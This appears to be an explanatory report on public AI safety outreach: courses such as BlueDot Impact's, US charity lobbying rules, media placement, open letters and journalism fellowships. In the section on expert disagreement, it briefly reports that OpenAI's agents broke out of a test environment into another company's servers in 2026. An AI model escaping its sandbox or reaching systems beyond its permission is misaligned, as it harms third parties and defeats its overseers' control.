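# Public and non-technical education about AI safety: courses, speakers, media work and their effect on policy

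## What is non-technical AI safety education, and whom is it meant to reach?

Non-technical AI safety education explains the risks of advanced artificial intelligence to people who neither build nor study AI systems. Charities and campaign groups provide it through courses, talks, press work, videos, advertising and private meetings with officials. Most of these groups belong to the AI safety field, a loose network of researchers, nonprofits and think tanks that formed around the worry that future AI systems could escape human control. Noah Wilson, who advocates such work, calls it "AI outreach" and gives it two aims: informing the public and growing the AI safety movement. Outreach can achieve one aim without the other, as when a student understands the arguments in a course but doesn't want to join the movement, or a viewer joins a campaign after watching a video that taught them very little.

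### One warning in four forms

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a 22-word statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both hold the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of the companies that build the most advanced AI systems.

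Headlines changed the warning that readers saw. The Center's own headline attributed it to top AI scientists and put the risk "on scale with nuclear war", which is stronger than the sentence they had signed. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) attributed it to executives instead, and a reader could fairly wonder why they were warning about their own product.

A course on the same one-sentence warning would run for weeks. Participants would read the case for it and the replies, and discuss the objections with a facilitator. A talk lasts an hour or less, but the audience can ask questions and judge the speaker in person. A private briefing for a lawmaker or a couple of aides may be just as short, and the conversation soon turns to what their office could do. These formats all present the same claim, but they differ in how many people they reach and how much of the argument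 they cover.

### What the warning means

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or permanently takes away humanity's control over its future. The worry centres on superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, says that many leading AI companies have stated the goal of building superintelligence in the coming decade.

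The argument runs roughly as follows. Companies are training ever more capable systems with little idea how the strongest ones reach their decisions. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, judges that the methods for controlling such systems "only barely work". If a system much more capable than its makers pursued an aim they had not intended, they might be unable to stop it. Someone could also cause a disaster by using AI to make a biological weapon.

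Experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported that most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. They think these claims overrate existing technology and underrate the complexity of the real world. The newspaper cited no survey for "most", and the disagreement may be smaller than it looks, since an expert can deny that the danger is imminent and still want governments to treat it as a priority. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of a test environment and into another company's servers. 80,000 Hours now suggests mentioning the episode in letters to politicians. It is good evidence that present systems can overstep the limits their makers set, but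 whether a future system could do so on a scale that threatens everyone is still in dispute.

### Four audiences

Only policymakers can make rules that bind every company. 80,000 Hours argues that the US government could easily stop a race to superintelligence if it made this its top priority, because only a few thousand people have the necessary expertise and the hardware comes from a handful of factories. Journalists choose which stories everyone else sees, and a company may answer a question from a reporter that it would ignore from a private citizen.

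Businesses matter because AI developers decide what to build and when to release it, and the far larger number of firms that buy AI can refuse a product or ask for proof that it is safe. Some companies and their investors also spend heavily on politics. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, describes Leading the Future, a network of political funds that launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry. Safety campaigners tend to treat businesses more as opponents or targets for protest than as an audience to educate.

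The general public can influence policy through its votes and its numbers. 80,000 Hours cites surveys of US congressional staff in which over 90% said that a visit or a personal email from a constituent would help sway an undecided member. These surveys report staff beliefs, which are weaker evidence than members changing their votes. Form letters have much less influence, so the public's power depends on people caring enough to write their own.

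### The chain from exposure to policy

Organisations justify outreach with a theory of change, an account of how an activity leads, step by step, to the result they want. The full account for AI safety outreach has six steps.

| Link | What it means | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | A person comes across the message | Views, readers, attendance |
| Understanding | The person can explain the argument | A test of knowledge |
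| Belief | The person thinks the claim is true | Surveys before and after, with a comparison group |
| Salience | The person ranks the issue high among others | Open questions about the most important issues |
| Action | The person writes, votes, donates or changes job | Records of what people did |
| Policy | A government or company changes its rules | Laws, budgets, company commitments |

The number of people reached is the easiest measure to collect and the least informative. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI risk, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that one of his videos flopped until he replaced the word "blackmail" in its title with "murder". It then drew 10 million views, but the new title did not make the video explain its subject any better. Long exposure to the argument doesn't guarantee belief either. The science presenter Hank Green made a paid post with ControlAI,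 a British campaign group, and interviewed a co-author of a book that predicts extinction, but he still told the newspaper that he leaned toward finding it "silly to think AI would kill us".

Large majorities in the US, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast, according to 80,000 Hours, but the issue is not yet extremely important to them. People who want the government to regulate AI can still vote based on other issues, such as food prices. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships.

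Even fewer people take action. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* estimates that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people attended a March 2026 protest outside the San Francisco office of Anthropic, another leading developer.

The links need not come in order. A minister may act after one briefing, with no change in public opinion. Salience can also rise while approval falls. Insulate Britain, a climate group, blocked major roads to demand home insulation, and the public disliked it. Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, still credits the group with making insulation a prominent issue, after which more moderate organisations won policy changes.

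Even if a change occurs at the last link, the outreach may not have caused it. The counterfactual effect of an activity is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose that 60 of the 100 people who took a course later write to their representative, but 50 of them would have written anyway because people who enrol already care. The counterfactual effect of the course is then 10 additional letter-writers. Nobody can observe how many would have written anyway, so researchers estimate the number from a comparison group, ideally one they chose at random.

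Observers can rarely measure how much public advocacy affected a law, so they rely on judgement. In 2025, 99 US senators voted to strike a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of the most advanced AI, had also opposed the moratorium. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the policy writer Anton Leicht judged that PauseAI's contribution "paled dramatically" beside the campaign against the moratorium by Steve Bannon, the populist broadcaster and former adviser to Donald Trump. If he is right, the vote would probably have gone the same way without PauseAI.

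### Education, advocacy and lobbying

In ordinary speech, education means helping people understand a subject well enough to form their own view, advocacy means arguing for a position, and lobbying means trying to change a particular law. US tax law distinguishes between them differently. Many AI safety organisations are American charities, so the legal distinctions affect what they say and to whom.

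Charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code pay no federal income tax, and their donors can deduct gifts. An "educational" organisation can qualify even if it takes a side. According to the Congressional Research Service's *501(c)(3) Organizations*, it must present the facts fully and fairly enough for the audience to reach its own conclusion. Distorting facts and relying heavily on inflammatory language both count against it. One group that supplied speakers for events set out to warn Americans about "an extreme political doctrine", but it failed the standard because it used innuendo and incomplete lists of people's affiliations to question their loyalty.

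Lobbying has a narrower definition. The IRS, the US tax authority, lets a charity do some lobbying as long as it is not a substantial part of its activities. If a charity chooses to have the IRS measure its lobbying by spending, it is subject to the tests in the federal regulation *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications* (eCFR). A message to a legislator is direct lobbying if it refers to specific legislation and takes a view on it. A message to the public is grass-roots lobbying only if it also encourages people to act on that legislation, for instance by giving a senator's telephone number.

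Under these tests, a charity can give a senator a paper on the dangers of superintelligence without lobbying, provided the paper takes no view on a specific proposal. A video that praises a bill by name is not normally grass-roots lobbying unless it also encourages viewers to act. Suggesting rules to a government agency does not count as lobbying, because agencies are not legislative bodies. A study can also endorse a bill without counting as lobbying if it sets out the facts fairly and does not directly urge readers to contact lawmakers. Alliance for Justice's *The Nonpartisan Analysis, Study, or Research Exception to IRS Lobbying Rules* recommends this exception to charities as a way to "maximize their advocacy while minimizing their lobbying expenses". A group's educational status is therefore poor evidence that its material is neutral.

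According to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, a charity's annual lobbying allowance is 20% of the first $500,000 it spends on its mission and a falling share of the rest, capped at $1 million. It pays a 25% tax on any excess. The regulation reproduced by Tax Notes limits grass-roots lobbying, which means urging the public to contact legislators, to a quarter of that allowance. A charity that spends $2 million a year on its mission could therefore spend $250,000 on lobbying, including at most $62,500 on grass-roots lobbying.

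Groups that want to lobby more can set up a second organisation under section 501(c)(4), which IRS rules allow to lobby as its sole activity. According to InfluenceWatch, a watchdog site with a conservative slant, the Center for AI Safety has a sister organisation of this kind, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The fund's senior policy counsel publicly thanked the California senators who backed an AI safety bill.

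### From elite institutions to a mass audience

For about a decade the field spoke mainly to elites. Rich technology donors gave hundreds of millions of dollars, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, to convince leading institutions that existential risk deserved attention. Many of the people this money supported went on to jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. The field focused on elites partly because it feared that publicity might set off an AI race. That fear had some basis, since Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* helped to inspire the founding of OpenAI.

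Transformer lists results that insiders could point to: President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute (which tests advanced models), and the transparency requirements in the EU's 2024 AI Act. But the Trump administration rescinded the order, and by November 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its act.

AI safety advocates began turning to the public in 2023 with open letters such as the extinction statement. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told Michael Vincent in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". Even so, in June 2025 NationofChange's *Where is the AI safety movement?* found that no event had galvanised the movement as Chernobyl had galvanised opponents of nuclear power. Later that year activists went on hunger strike outside AI companies, and the Future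 of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, which made "strong public buy-in" one of two conditions for lifting the ban. By spring 2026 safety groups were training and paying online video creators.

Not everyone in the field welcomed this. *Should AI safety be a mass movement?*, a forum post, tentatively favours reaching policymakers and experts first. Leicht objects much more strongly. He argues that people join a movement for a specific demand and judge its success by that demand, but demands in AI policy quickly become outdated. A campaign to stop at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, would be unworkable today. Experts can drop such a demand, but people who marched for it may feel betrayed. Road safety campaigners could shift from seat belts to speed limits and still measure progress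 by the number of deaths, but nobody can observe whether the risk of extinction is falling. He therefore expects a safety movement to shift towards more popular causes, such as jobs or hostility to technology companies.

He also fears that existing public support could be discredited. He says the moratorium failed because senators believed the opposition was genuine. Once critics can trace a movement to a few donors, they can dismiss all public concern as astroturf, which is manufactured support made to look spontaneous.

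Those who want a broad base reply that staying quiet has drawbacks too. Transformer argues that the field's insularity left a vacuum, which industry lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalised individuals filled. Worries about jobs or surveillance could bring people to the larger issue. "It doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet," said Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First, referring to the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. 80,000 Hours argues that politicians dread blame for a disaster that voters had warned them about, and that insiders are too few to create that pressure. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab adds that many specialists underestimate the public's ability to follow a complex subject.

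Both sides accept that the public already leans towards regulation, but they disagree about how that opinion could change policy. 80,000 Hours thinks the issue isn't salient enough. Leicht doubts that a lack of general support is the main obstacle, and expects organised attempts to raise support to backfire. His essay gives reasons for that forecast but no measurements, and the evidence since then is ambiguous. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead on AI, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of the technology, much as Leicht predicted opponents would. That accusation doesn't show whether lawmakers now discount their constituents' letters.

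Time is a particular problem for those trying to build a movement. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British campaign against the slave trade, which changed minds quickly. But the act that banned the trade came twenty years after the campaign's committee was founded in 1787, which is far too long for anyone who expects superintelligence within a decade.

The camps' practical proposals are more alike than their slogans suggest. Leicht favours narrow organisations that speak for a real constituency, such as the youth advocacy group Encode, and sees room for similar groups among workers and artists. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, another forum post, recommends that safety advocates go to unions, churches and town halls. But Leicht thinks such organisations do less harm to the field when outsiders cannot identify them as primarily about AI safety, while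 the post calls for advocates to state their agenda from the start.

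## How do courses for non-specialists work, and what do their graduates do?

BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit headquartered in San Francisco, runs the courses that people in AI safety most often recommend to newcomers. BlueDot Impact's *About us* reports $71 million in funding, 20 staff and more than 10,000 people trained. The courses are free, take 25 to 40 hours and meet online in small groups. Because participants spend so many hours on the arguments, courses are a good place to check whether people come to really understand them. Courses also produce records of who applied, who attended and what jobs people took later.

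### From a reading group to a training organisation

Jamie Bernardi, one of BlueDot's founders, ran a casual reading group in Cambridge on technical AI safety papers. He writes in *How Educational Courses Help Build Fields* (2024) that newcomers couldn't follow the discussion and left, while regulars had to keep explaining the same basic ideas. Dewi Erwan, now BlueDot's chief executive, worked with Richard Ngo, then a PhD student at the university, on a curriculum to prepare people for the group. Erwan was planning a larger course in Cambridge when the pandemic began, so he opened applications online. In the second round, 230 people from around the world applied.

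In *Jamie Bernardi*, an article for his old college's magazine, Bernardi (2023) says he began running the courses in 2021 and meant to continue his own research alongside them, but demand grew too quickly. He and two colleagues founded BlueDot in August 2022 with a seed grant from a philanthropic foundation.

Some people already in the field thought the course was a bad idea. They had learned from the original papers and posts, and they expected any serious newcomer to do the same. Bernardi grants that people willing to do this would probably make good researchers, but replies that they have many other uses for their time. Critics also feared that a course would spread the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and so inspire some participants to build it. Bernardi took this concern seriously, but he answers that most applicants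 wanted to work on safety, and that after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 a small course could add little to the attention AGI already had.

### How a course works

A course designer's first job is to choose the readings. In 2020 the usual advice to a beginner was to read everything on a specialist forum or to talk to researchers. The forum had no order and mixed important work with half-formed ideas, and talking to researchers favoured people confident enough to ask. Course designers pick out the best material and put it in sequence. Bernardi acknowledges that in doing so they also frame the problem as they see it.

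Participants then work through the readings in groups. *AGI Strategy*, BlueDot Impact's page for its introductory course, describes five rounds, each with three hours of reading and writing followed by a two-hour video meeting of about eight people with a facilitator. Participants can do one round a day for five days or one a week for five weeks. Both versions take 25 hours and lead to a digital certificate.

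Anyone can read the materials online, but BlueDot Impact chooses who joins a group. In April 2026 it was rejecting more than half of applicants to AGI Strategy and about 75% of applicants to its governance course. It looks for people who are already "taking action", for example by applying for jobs, writing or going to events, and has turned down people from prestigious institutions who wrote three-word applications. It also asks applicants to consider whether they will act fully on the course within six months.

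Difficulty finding facilitators used to limit the courses' growth. In 2022 the organisers looked for them by sending last-minute messages to people they knew. BlueDot now recruits teaching fellows, who work at least half-time and lead five to ten courses each. It watches candidates run a mock discussion before hiring them.

Much of the remaining work is scheduling. Jones (2024), in *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, describes how applicants enter their free hours and software groups people who have matching hours and similar experience. Participants in the March 2024 round made 1,052 requests to change groups. BlueDot tried to remove anyone who missed two sessions in a row, but a bug sent removal notices to some people who had attended. To earn a certificate, participants had to attend almost every session, or attend most of them and submit a project of at least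 moderate quality.

BlueDot considered charging for its courses but decided against it. Some applicants would have distrusted a course that cost less than $500, while others would not have paid more than $85. According to Jones, several very strong candidates said that any cost would stop them, and civil servants and students said this most often. A fee would therefore have kept out many of the people who might later work on policy.

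### What participants study

In the first unit of BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* course, participants consider what future they want, then learn about the race to build AGI and the people involved in it. The second unit covers the technical trends behind AI progress and whether that progress will speed up. In the third, participants map possible harms and study one in depth. They can choose the concentration of power, a pandemic, the collapse of critical infrastructure, or "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over their work and decisions. The fourth unit covers three layers of defence: preventing dangerous training, constraining dangerous capabilities and withstanding dangerous actions.

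None of this requires programming, but the course steers participants towards action. On the course page, BlueDot addresses readers who doubt that the companies have a serious plan and who want to change that, and promises them "concrete next steps". BlueDot says that recent groups have included teachers, lawyers and community organisers. It sends complete beginners to a free course that they take alone in about 90 minutes.

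BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance* describes a longer course on the decisions that governments and other institutions face as AI grows more capable. The course has six units, each with four to five hours of reading and exercises and a two-hour discussion, for a total of about 40 hours. Most examples come from the United States, with others from Britain, the EU and China. The course is for engineers curious about policy, professionals in fields such as law, diplomacy and journalism, and people considering a career in AI governance. In April 2026 BlueDot required applicants to have taken AGI Strategy or have an equivalent background. By November it no longer asked for a previous course but still recommended some familiarity with AI's capabilities and risks.

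BlueDot Impact has also tried teaching in person. Its *Context Week* describes a residential experiment in Berkeley from 31 August to 3 September 2026, with 24 participants. Some were exploring AI safety and others already worked in it. They read primary sources, debated assigned positions, wrote about desirable futures and compared strategies for dealing with advanced AI. Arguing an assigned side is a sensible way to help people understand a view they reject. Participants also had one-to-one conversations with practitioners and drafted memos on their career options. BlueDot reports no outcomes on the page, and a single group of 24, some of them already in the field, would provide little evidence on whether four days together work better than five weeks online.

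### Who finishes, and what they learn

Bernardi puts the completion rate of BlueDot's courses at 75 to 80%, compared with about 20% for large open online courses, which anyone can join. Part of the gap arises because BlueDot selects its participants through competitive written applications.

The group format appears to make a smaller difference in records from Ruzuku, a company that sells software for online courses. Students completed 53.4% of enrolments in scheduled cohort courses and 41.9% of those in courses open at any time. Even that gap may not come from the format, because people who commit to a timetable may be keener to begin with. Ruzuku warns that its records don't prove why students finish.

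Completion rates also depend on what an organisation counts as completion. BlueDot Impact reports that 67% of participants attended the eighth session of its technical course on AI alignment (how to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend) that began in June 2024. Half submitted a project, up from 36% in the previous round. BlueDot rated 56% of the submitted projects as high quality, so about 28% of all participants produced a high-quality project. As recently as the start of 2023, BlueDot did not track attendance reliably or know whether students did the reading.

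Evidence of learning is more limited. BlueDot based its review of the 2024 course on interviews, exercises, projects and facilitators' impressions. It concluded that participants learned about the main techniques very well, but that the course did only an okay job of building their motivation and skills. One common failure it listed was that participants did not grasp how serious a catastrophe could be. These were volunteers who had spent weeks on the subject, so a short video or talk is unlikely to convey this better.

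The course included comprehension questions, but participants marked their own answers. BlueDot could learn more by giving the same short test before and after a course and having someone else mark it. It could also ask participants to state the best objections to the case for AI risk, which would show whether they understood both sides of the debate.

### What the class of 2022 did next

BlueDot's most detailed evaluation of its graduates covers the alignment course its founders ran in 2022. They received 450 applications and offered 342 places, at a cost of £440 per student. In 2024 BlueDot searched for the participants online, surveyed them and compared what they were doing with the plans in their applications. It found 123 working about full-time on AI safety, which it gave as 37% of the cohort, implying a cohort of roughly 330.

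| Participants | Number | Share of about 330 |
|---|---|---|
| Working about full-time on AI safety in 2024 | 123 | 37% |
| of whom: already working on it at the start | 18 | 5% |
| of whom: hoped to work on it when they applied | 85 | 26% |
| of whom: had no interest in such a career when they applied, or no plan | 20 | 6% |

The 37% is larger than the effect BlueDot claims for the course. BlueDot credits the course with bringing in only the last group, the 20 people whose applications showed no interest in an AI safety career. On that estimate, the course accounts for about 16% of the 123 people in the field and changed the careers of about 6% of all participants. BlueDot's account is slightly inconsistent, because it first says that most of the 20 would not otherwise be working on AI safety and later counts all of them.

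Teaching 342 people at £440 each would cost about £150,000. If the course did redirect 20 careers, that is about £7,500 per career, which is a low price given that a few months of one researcher's salary could exceed it.

But the number is uncertain, because BlueDot inferred it from participants' applications and from what they said about the course two years later. People who have changed career may give too much credit to a course they enjoyed, especially when the organisation that ran it is asking. ChatGPT also came out during those two years and made AI risk front-page news, so some of the 20 might have moved into the field without any course. The estimate could also be too low, because some of the 85 who already hoped to work on AI safety might have given up without the course's readings, contacts and encouragement. BlueDot says the course helped this group find good roles sooner, but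 does not say how much sooner.

A comparison group would narrow the range. The organisers turned down about 108 applicants in 2022, and BlueDot could have searched for them online in the same way. If 25% of them were also working on AI safety, the 37% would be much less impressive. Rejected applicants were probably weaker candidates, so the comparison would tend to overstate the course's effect. Admitting borderline applicants by lottery would allow a fairer comparison, and BlueDot now has enough of them to do this.

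These results may also not apply to courses for non-specialists. The 2022 course was technical and took about five hours a week for eight weeks. A software engineer who finished it could look for a research job that used skills they already had, while a teacher or lawyer who finishes AGI Strategy faces a different job market. BlueDot has also changed its teaching since 2022, when participants got a static reading list and a few open-ended discussion prompts. It expects its current courses to have more effect, and they may well, but we can't confirm that from the 2022 figures.

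The 200 or so participants who did not end up working on AI safety are more relevant to public education. Some may have explained the subject to colleagues, written to a politician or changed how they voted. BlueDot did not report on any of this, so its evaluation doesn't show how the course affected them.

### The claim that a quarter of graduates find impactful roles

BlueDot Impact now says on its home page that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months" of completing a course. It does not define an impactful role there or explain how it arrived at the figure.

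The 25% figure is hard to reconcile with BlueDot's other numbers. A quarter of 10,000 people is 2,500, but BlueDot Impact says only "100s" of the people it has trained now work on making AI go well. In October 2026, Erwan estimated on a podcast published by BlueDot Impact that two to three thousand people worldwide worked full-time on that problem. If the 25% referred to everyone BlueDot had trained, its graduates would make up almost the whole field.

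The claims could still be compatible. "Graduates" may mean only those who finished, and many of them may have finished less than six months ago. Impactful roles may include fellowships, part-time jobs or work in biosecurity, which BlueDot also teaches. Some graduates may already have worked in AI safety and moved to a better job. Without a definition, readers cannot tell which of these explains the difference.

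The totals also need dates because they changed quickly. BlueDot Impact lists 400 participants in its first course in 2022, then 900 people trained in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. In March 2026, a summary of its home page on Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, gave over 6,000 alumni. A profile on a jobs site gave over 7,000 in April. A description still online in July gave over 5,000, but this was evidently out of date. By November, BlueDot claimed more than 10,000. The 25% figure appeared in both March and November, although the number of alumni had grown by about 4,000 in between. BlueDot may have recalculated it and got the same result, or left the old figure in place.

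Even if the 25% figure is accurate, it does not measure the effect of the courses. BlueDot selects people who are already applying for jobs and intend to act within six months, so many of them would probably have found a role anyway. It also offers career grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to leave their jobs to work in AI safety. When someone takes both a course and a grant, the grant may have mattered more than the course.

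### Courses with other aims

Other organisations offer similar material with less emphasis on careers. The Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 extinction statement, offers a free textbook by its director, Dan Hendrycks, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024). It has also run a free online course based on the book. The book covers malicious use, competitive races, accidents and loss of control. It draws on older subjects such as safety engineering, economics and moral philosophy, which makes it similar to a university text and gives readers from those subjects a familiar starting point.

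Lens Academy, a smaller provider, built a six-week introduction around a single book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for the claim in its title. In a discussion of *Reflections on Lens Academy*, a participant's account of the course, the academy's founder says the book isn't perfect but makes a fairly compelling introductory argument about AI takeover. A single book is easier for a beginner to follow than dozens of articles, but it makes the course more likely to be one-sided unless the facilitator raises objections.

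Elements of AI shows how much larger a course for the general public can be. The University of Helsinki and the technology company Reaktor launched it in 2018 to teach the basics of AI to 1% of Finns, and later offered it across the EU in many languages. It is free and requires no application, and people study alone at their own pace. More than a million people have enrolled, at least a hundred times as many as BlueDot says it has trained, but that figure counts everyone who signed up, whether or not they finished the course, which takes weeks.

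Elements of AI teaches search, probability, machine learning and neural networks, and its final chapter covers bias, privacy and jobs. That chapter treats the idea that a superintelligence could emerge by accident as naive. Most safety campaigners would be disappointed by this content. The course shows that free teaching can reach a mass audience, but a course about existential risk might not attract as many people. Finns had an everyday reason to enrol in Elements of AI, since AI was about to affect their work.

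### Training that the law requires

European law has given firms a reason to pay for training in AI. As adopted in 2024, Article 4 of the EU AI Act required companies that provide or use AI systems to do their best to ensure that staff who deal with them have sufficient "AI literacy". The duty took effect in February 2025. Later that year, in the amendments known as the Omnibus, the European Commission proposed dropping this requirement and having the EU and national governments encourage such training instead.

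Under either approach, the training's content depends on what literacy means. The act as adopted defines it as the skills and knowledge people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. Staff should consider the system they use and the people it affects. A hospital might teach its doctors when to distrust a diagnostic tool, and a recruitment firm might teach its staff to look for bias in a ranking of candidates. Wrong diagnoses and biased rankings are safety risks in the ordinary sense. But a firm could train its staff well without mentioning superintelligence or the loss of human control, and most firms have no business reason to discuss either.

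BlueDot doesn't compete for this market. In posts from April 2026, it advises people who need help with the EU AI Act to look for a professional certificate elsewhere, and says its introductory course doesn't cover bias in hiring software or measures of fairness. Training for the legal duty and courses on AI safety thus teach largely different subjects to different people, though both go by names such as "AI governance".

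### Educating the public or recruiting a workforce?

The main purpose of BlueDot's courses is to recruit. When its founders announced BlueDot Impact, they said they wanted to increase the number of people working on important problems. Its stated mission is now to "build the workforce that protects humanity", and its profile on a jobs site says that the goal "isn't just to educate people". In an undated post, BlueDot Impact says it wants the number of people working full-time on AI safety to rise from about 2,000 to 100,000 by 2030.

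BlueDot's admissions rules fit that purpose, because they discourage people who are undecided, mildly curious or never going to work on AI, who would all belong in a course for the public. One of its posts describes the governance course as part of "a pipeline into the institutions that govern frontier AI" (the most advanced systems). Another calls the AGI Strategy course the "primary feeder" for a programme that helps people start new organisations. BlueDot would interview the best participants before inviting them to the programme.

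Some of BlueDot's work reaches a wider audience. Anyone can use the readings, and local groups teach from them or run their own courses for people BlueDot rejects. Bernardi wrote in 2023 that BlueDot was teaching British policymakers responsible for AI regulation. *AGI Strategy for Leaders in Government* has since adapted BlueDot's curriculum into a five-week series for officials. Universities also teach officials. Stanford University (2025) describes a one-day workshop on its campus for 35 California policymakers in December 2024. BlueDot also offers grants to journalists and video makers who explain AI risks, and their work could reach far more people than its discussion groups do.

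A small, selective course could still affect policy. If one graduate of the governance course drafts a country's AI rules, that may matter more than a thousand people finishing an introductory course and returning to their usual work. This would be the older strategy of influencing institutions from within, but with entry open to more people. Those who want a mass movement need evidence that ordinary people finish a course, understand the arguments and then treat AI as a more important issue. BlueDot's career figures, however good, cannot provide that evidence.

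## How do AI safety organisations get into the news, and does coverage matter?

Press officers use the term "media placement" for getting a story, article, interview or expert into an outlet that their organisation does not own. AI safety groups want placements because they reach many people and because a claim is more credible when an independent editor has chosen to print it. One newspaper article can reach more people in a morning than BlueDot has taught since 2022, and the organisation that supplied the story pays nothing for the space. But the organisation gives up control, because a reporter decides what the story is and an editor writes the headline.

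### Five routes into the press

The simplest approach is a pitch, a short message that offers a reporter a story. The organisation's press officer writes to a reporter who already covers AI and explains in a few sentences what is new, why it matters this week, which documents support it and who is willing to talk. Offering the story as an exclusive makes it more attractive to that reporter's outlet, but the organisation then can't offer it to others for a while. An interested reporter checks the claims and calls other people, usually including the company under criticism. The published story may differ a good deal from the pitch, and many pitches lead to no story at all.

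Offering an expert for comment takes less work. When a company releases a new model or admits to an accident, reporters need someone to explain it within hours. A group that has already sent them a name, a phone number and two quotable sentences has a good chance of appearing in the article. The story would have run anyway, though, so the comment can at most change how the article explains the event.

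An opinion article, or op-ed, lets an organisation make its argument in its own words. The writer ties the argument to something in the news, keeps the article to about 800 words and sends it to one opinion editor at a time, since newspapers generally want exclusive use. If the editor declines or doesn't reply within a few days, the writer tries the next paper. A small group can recruit a professor as co-author to give the article more authority.

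A richer group can pay someone to write and place an op-ed. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) puts the going rate in Washington at $5,000 to $25,000. Even organisations with their own staff writers struggle to get into the top newspapers. In 2015, scholars at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published 944 op-eds, but only 73 ran in top-ten newspapers.

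Groups with a research report to release often use an embargo. They send the full text to selected reporters several days early, and the reporters agree not to publish before a set time. This gives the reporters time to read the report and ask outside experts about its quality without fear that a rival will publish first. The organisation may get several articles on the same morning instead of one. But an embargo is only a promise, and a reporter who never agreed to it can publish at once.

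An organisation with no findings to release can create news, for example by holding a march, staging a hunger strike or publishing an open letter.

### Open letters as news

A good open letter combines several of these methods. Organisers write a text short enough for busy people to approve, then privately collect signatures from a first group of famous people. They can then show reporters the text and names under embargo, find signatories who will give interviews, and invite the public to sign once the first stories are out. Reporters cover the letter because of who signed it, so it need not contain any new facts about AI.

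| Letter | Organiser | Request | Some of the signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | AI labs should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | The world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority | Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
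| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Hinton, Bengio, Steve Bannon |

Organisers have to balance the strength of a demand against the range of people who will sign it. The pause letter made a precise request of a few companies, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. Two months later all three signed the extinction statement, which made no specific request of them. Their warning that their own technology might kill everyone was hard for editors to ignore, but a government could agree with it without doing anything. The 2025 statement made a definite demand again. The company heads did not sign it, but people from well outside the field did, including Bannon and Prince Harry.

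No leading company paused in 2023, and the letter's threshold soon went out of date, as one would expect if Leicht is right. The letter also drew criticism from researchers whose work it cited, who objected that it focused on hypothetical future minds and neglected the harm companies were already doing with AI. The news coverage included their objection, and the organisers could do little about it.

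### Paying for journalists

All these methods depend on a newsroom having a reporter with the time and knowledge to cover the story. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit launched in 2022, pays for more such reporters.

*Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* describes a programme that runs from June 2026 to May 2027. Fellows get ten weeks of training in AI journalism and a week-long summit in the San Francisco Bay Area, then spend nine months in a newsroom. Hosts in the previous year included The Guardian, Bloomberg and Time. Stipends range from $60,000 to $80,000 depending on location, and from $90,000 to $110,000 for senior fellows, who have at least five years of relevant experience. According to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, the programme had seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025. Sixteen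 stipends at the 2026 rates would cost between about $1 million and $1.8 million.

Tarbell also pays for single stories. CASW's *Tarbell Grants for AI Journalism*, a notice for science writers, describes grants of $1,000 to $20,000 for original reporting in established outlets. The 2026 round covered six subjects: the leading AI companies, policy and politics, explanatory articles, government and military use, effects on work, and developments in China. Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting*, reported that freelancers and staff reporters anywhere in the world could apply, and that the money could pay for their own time.

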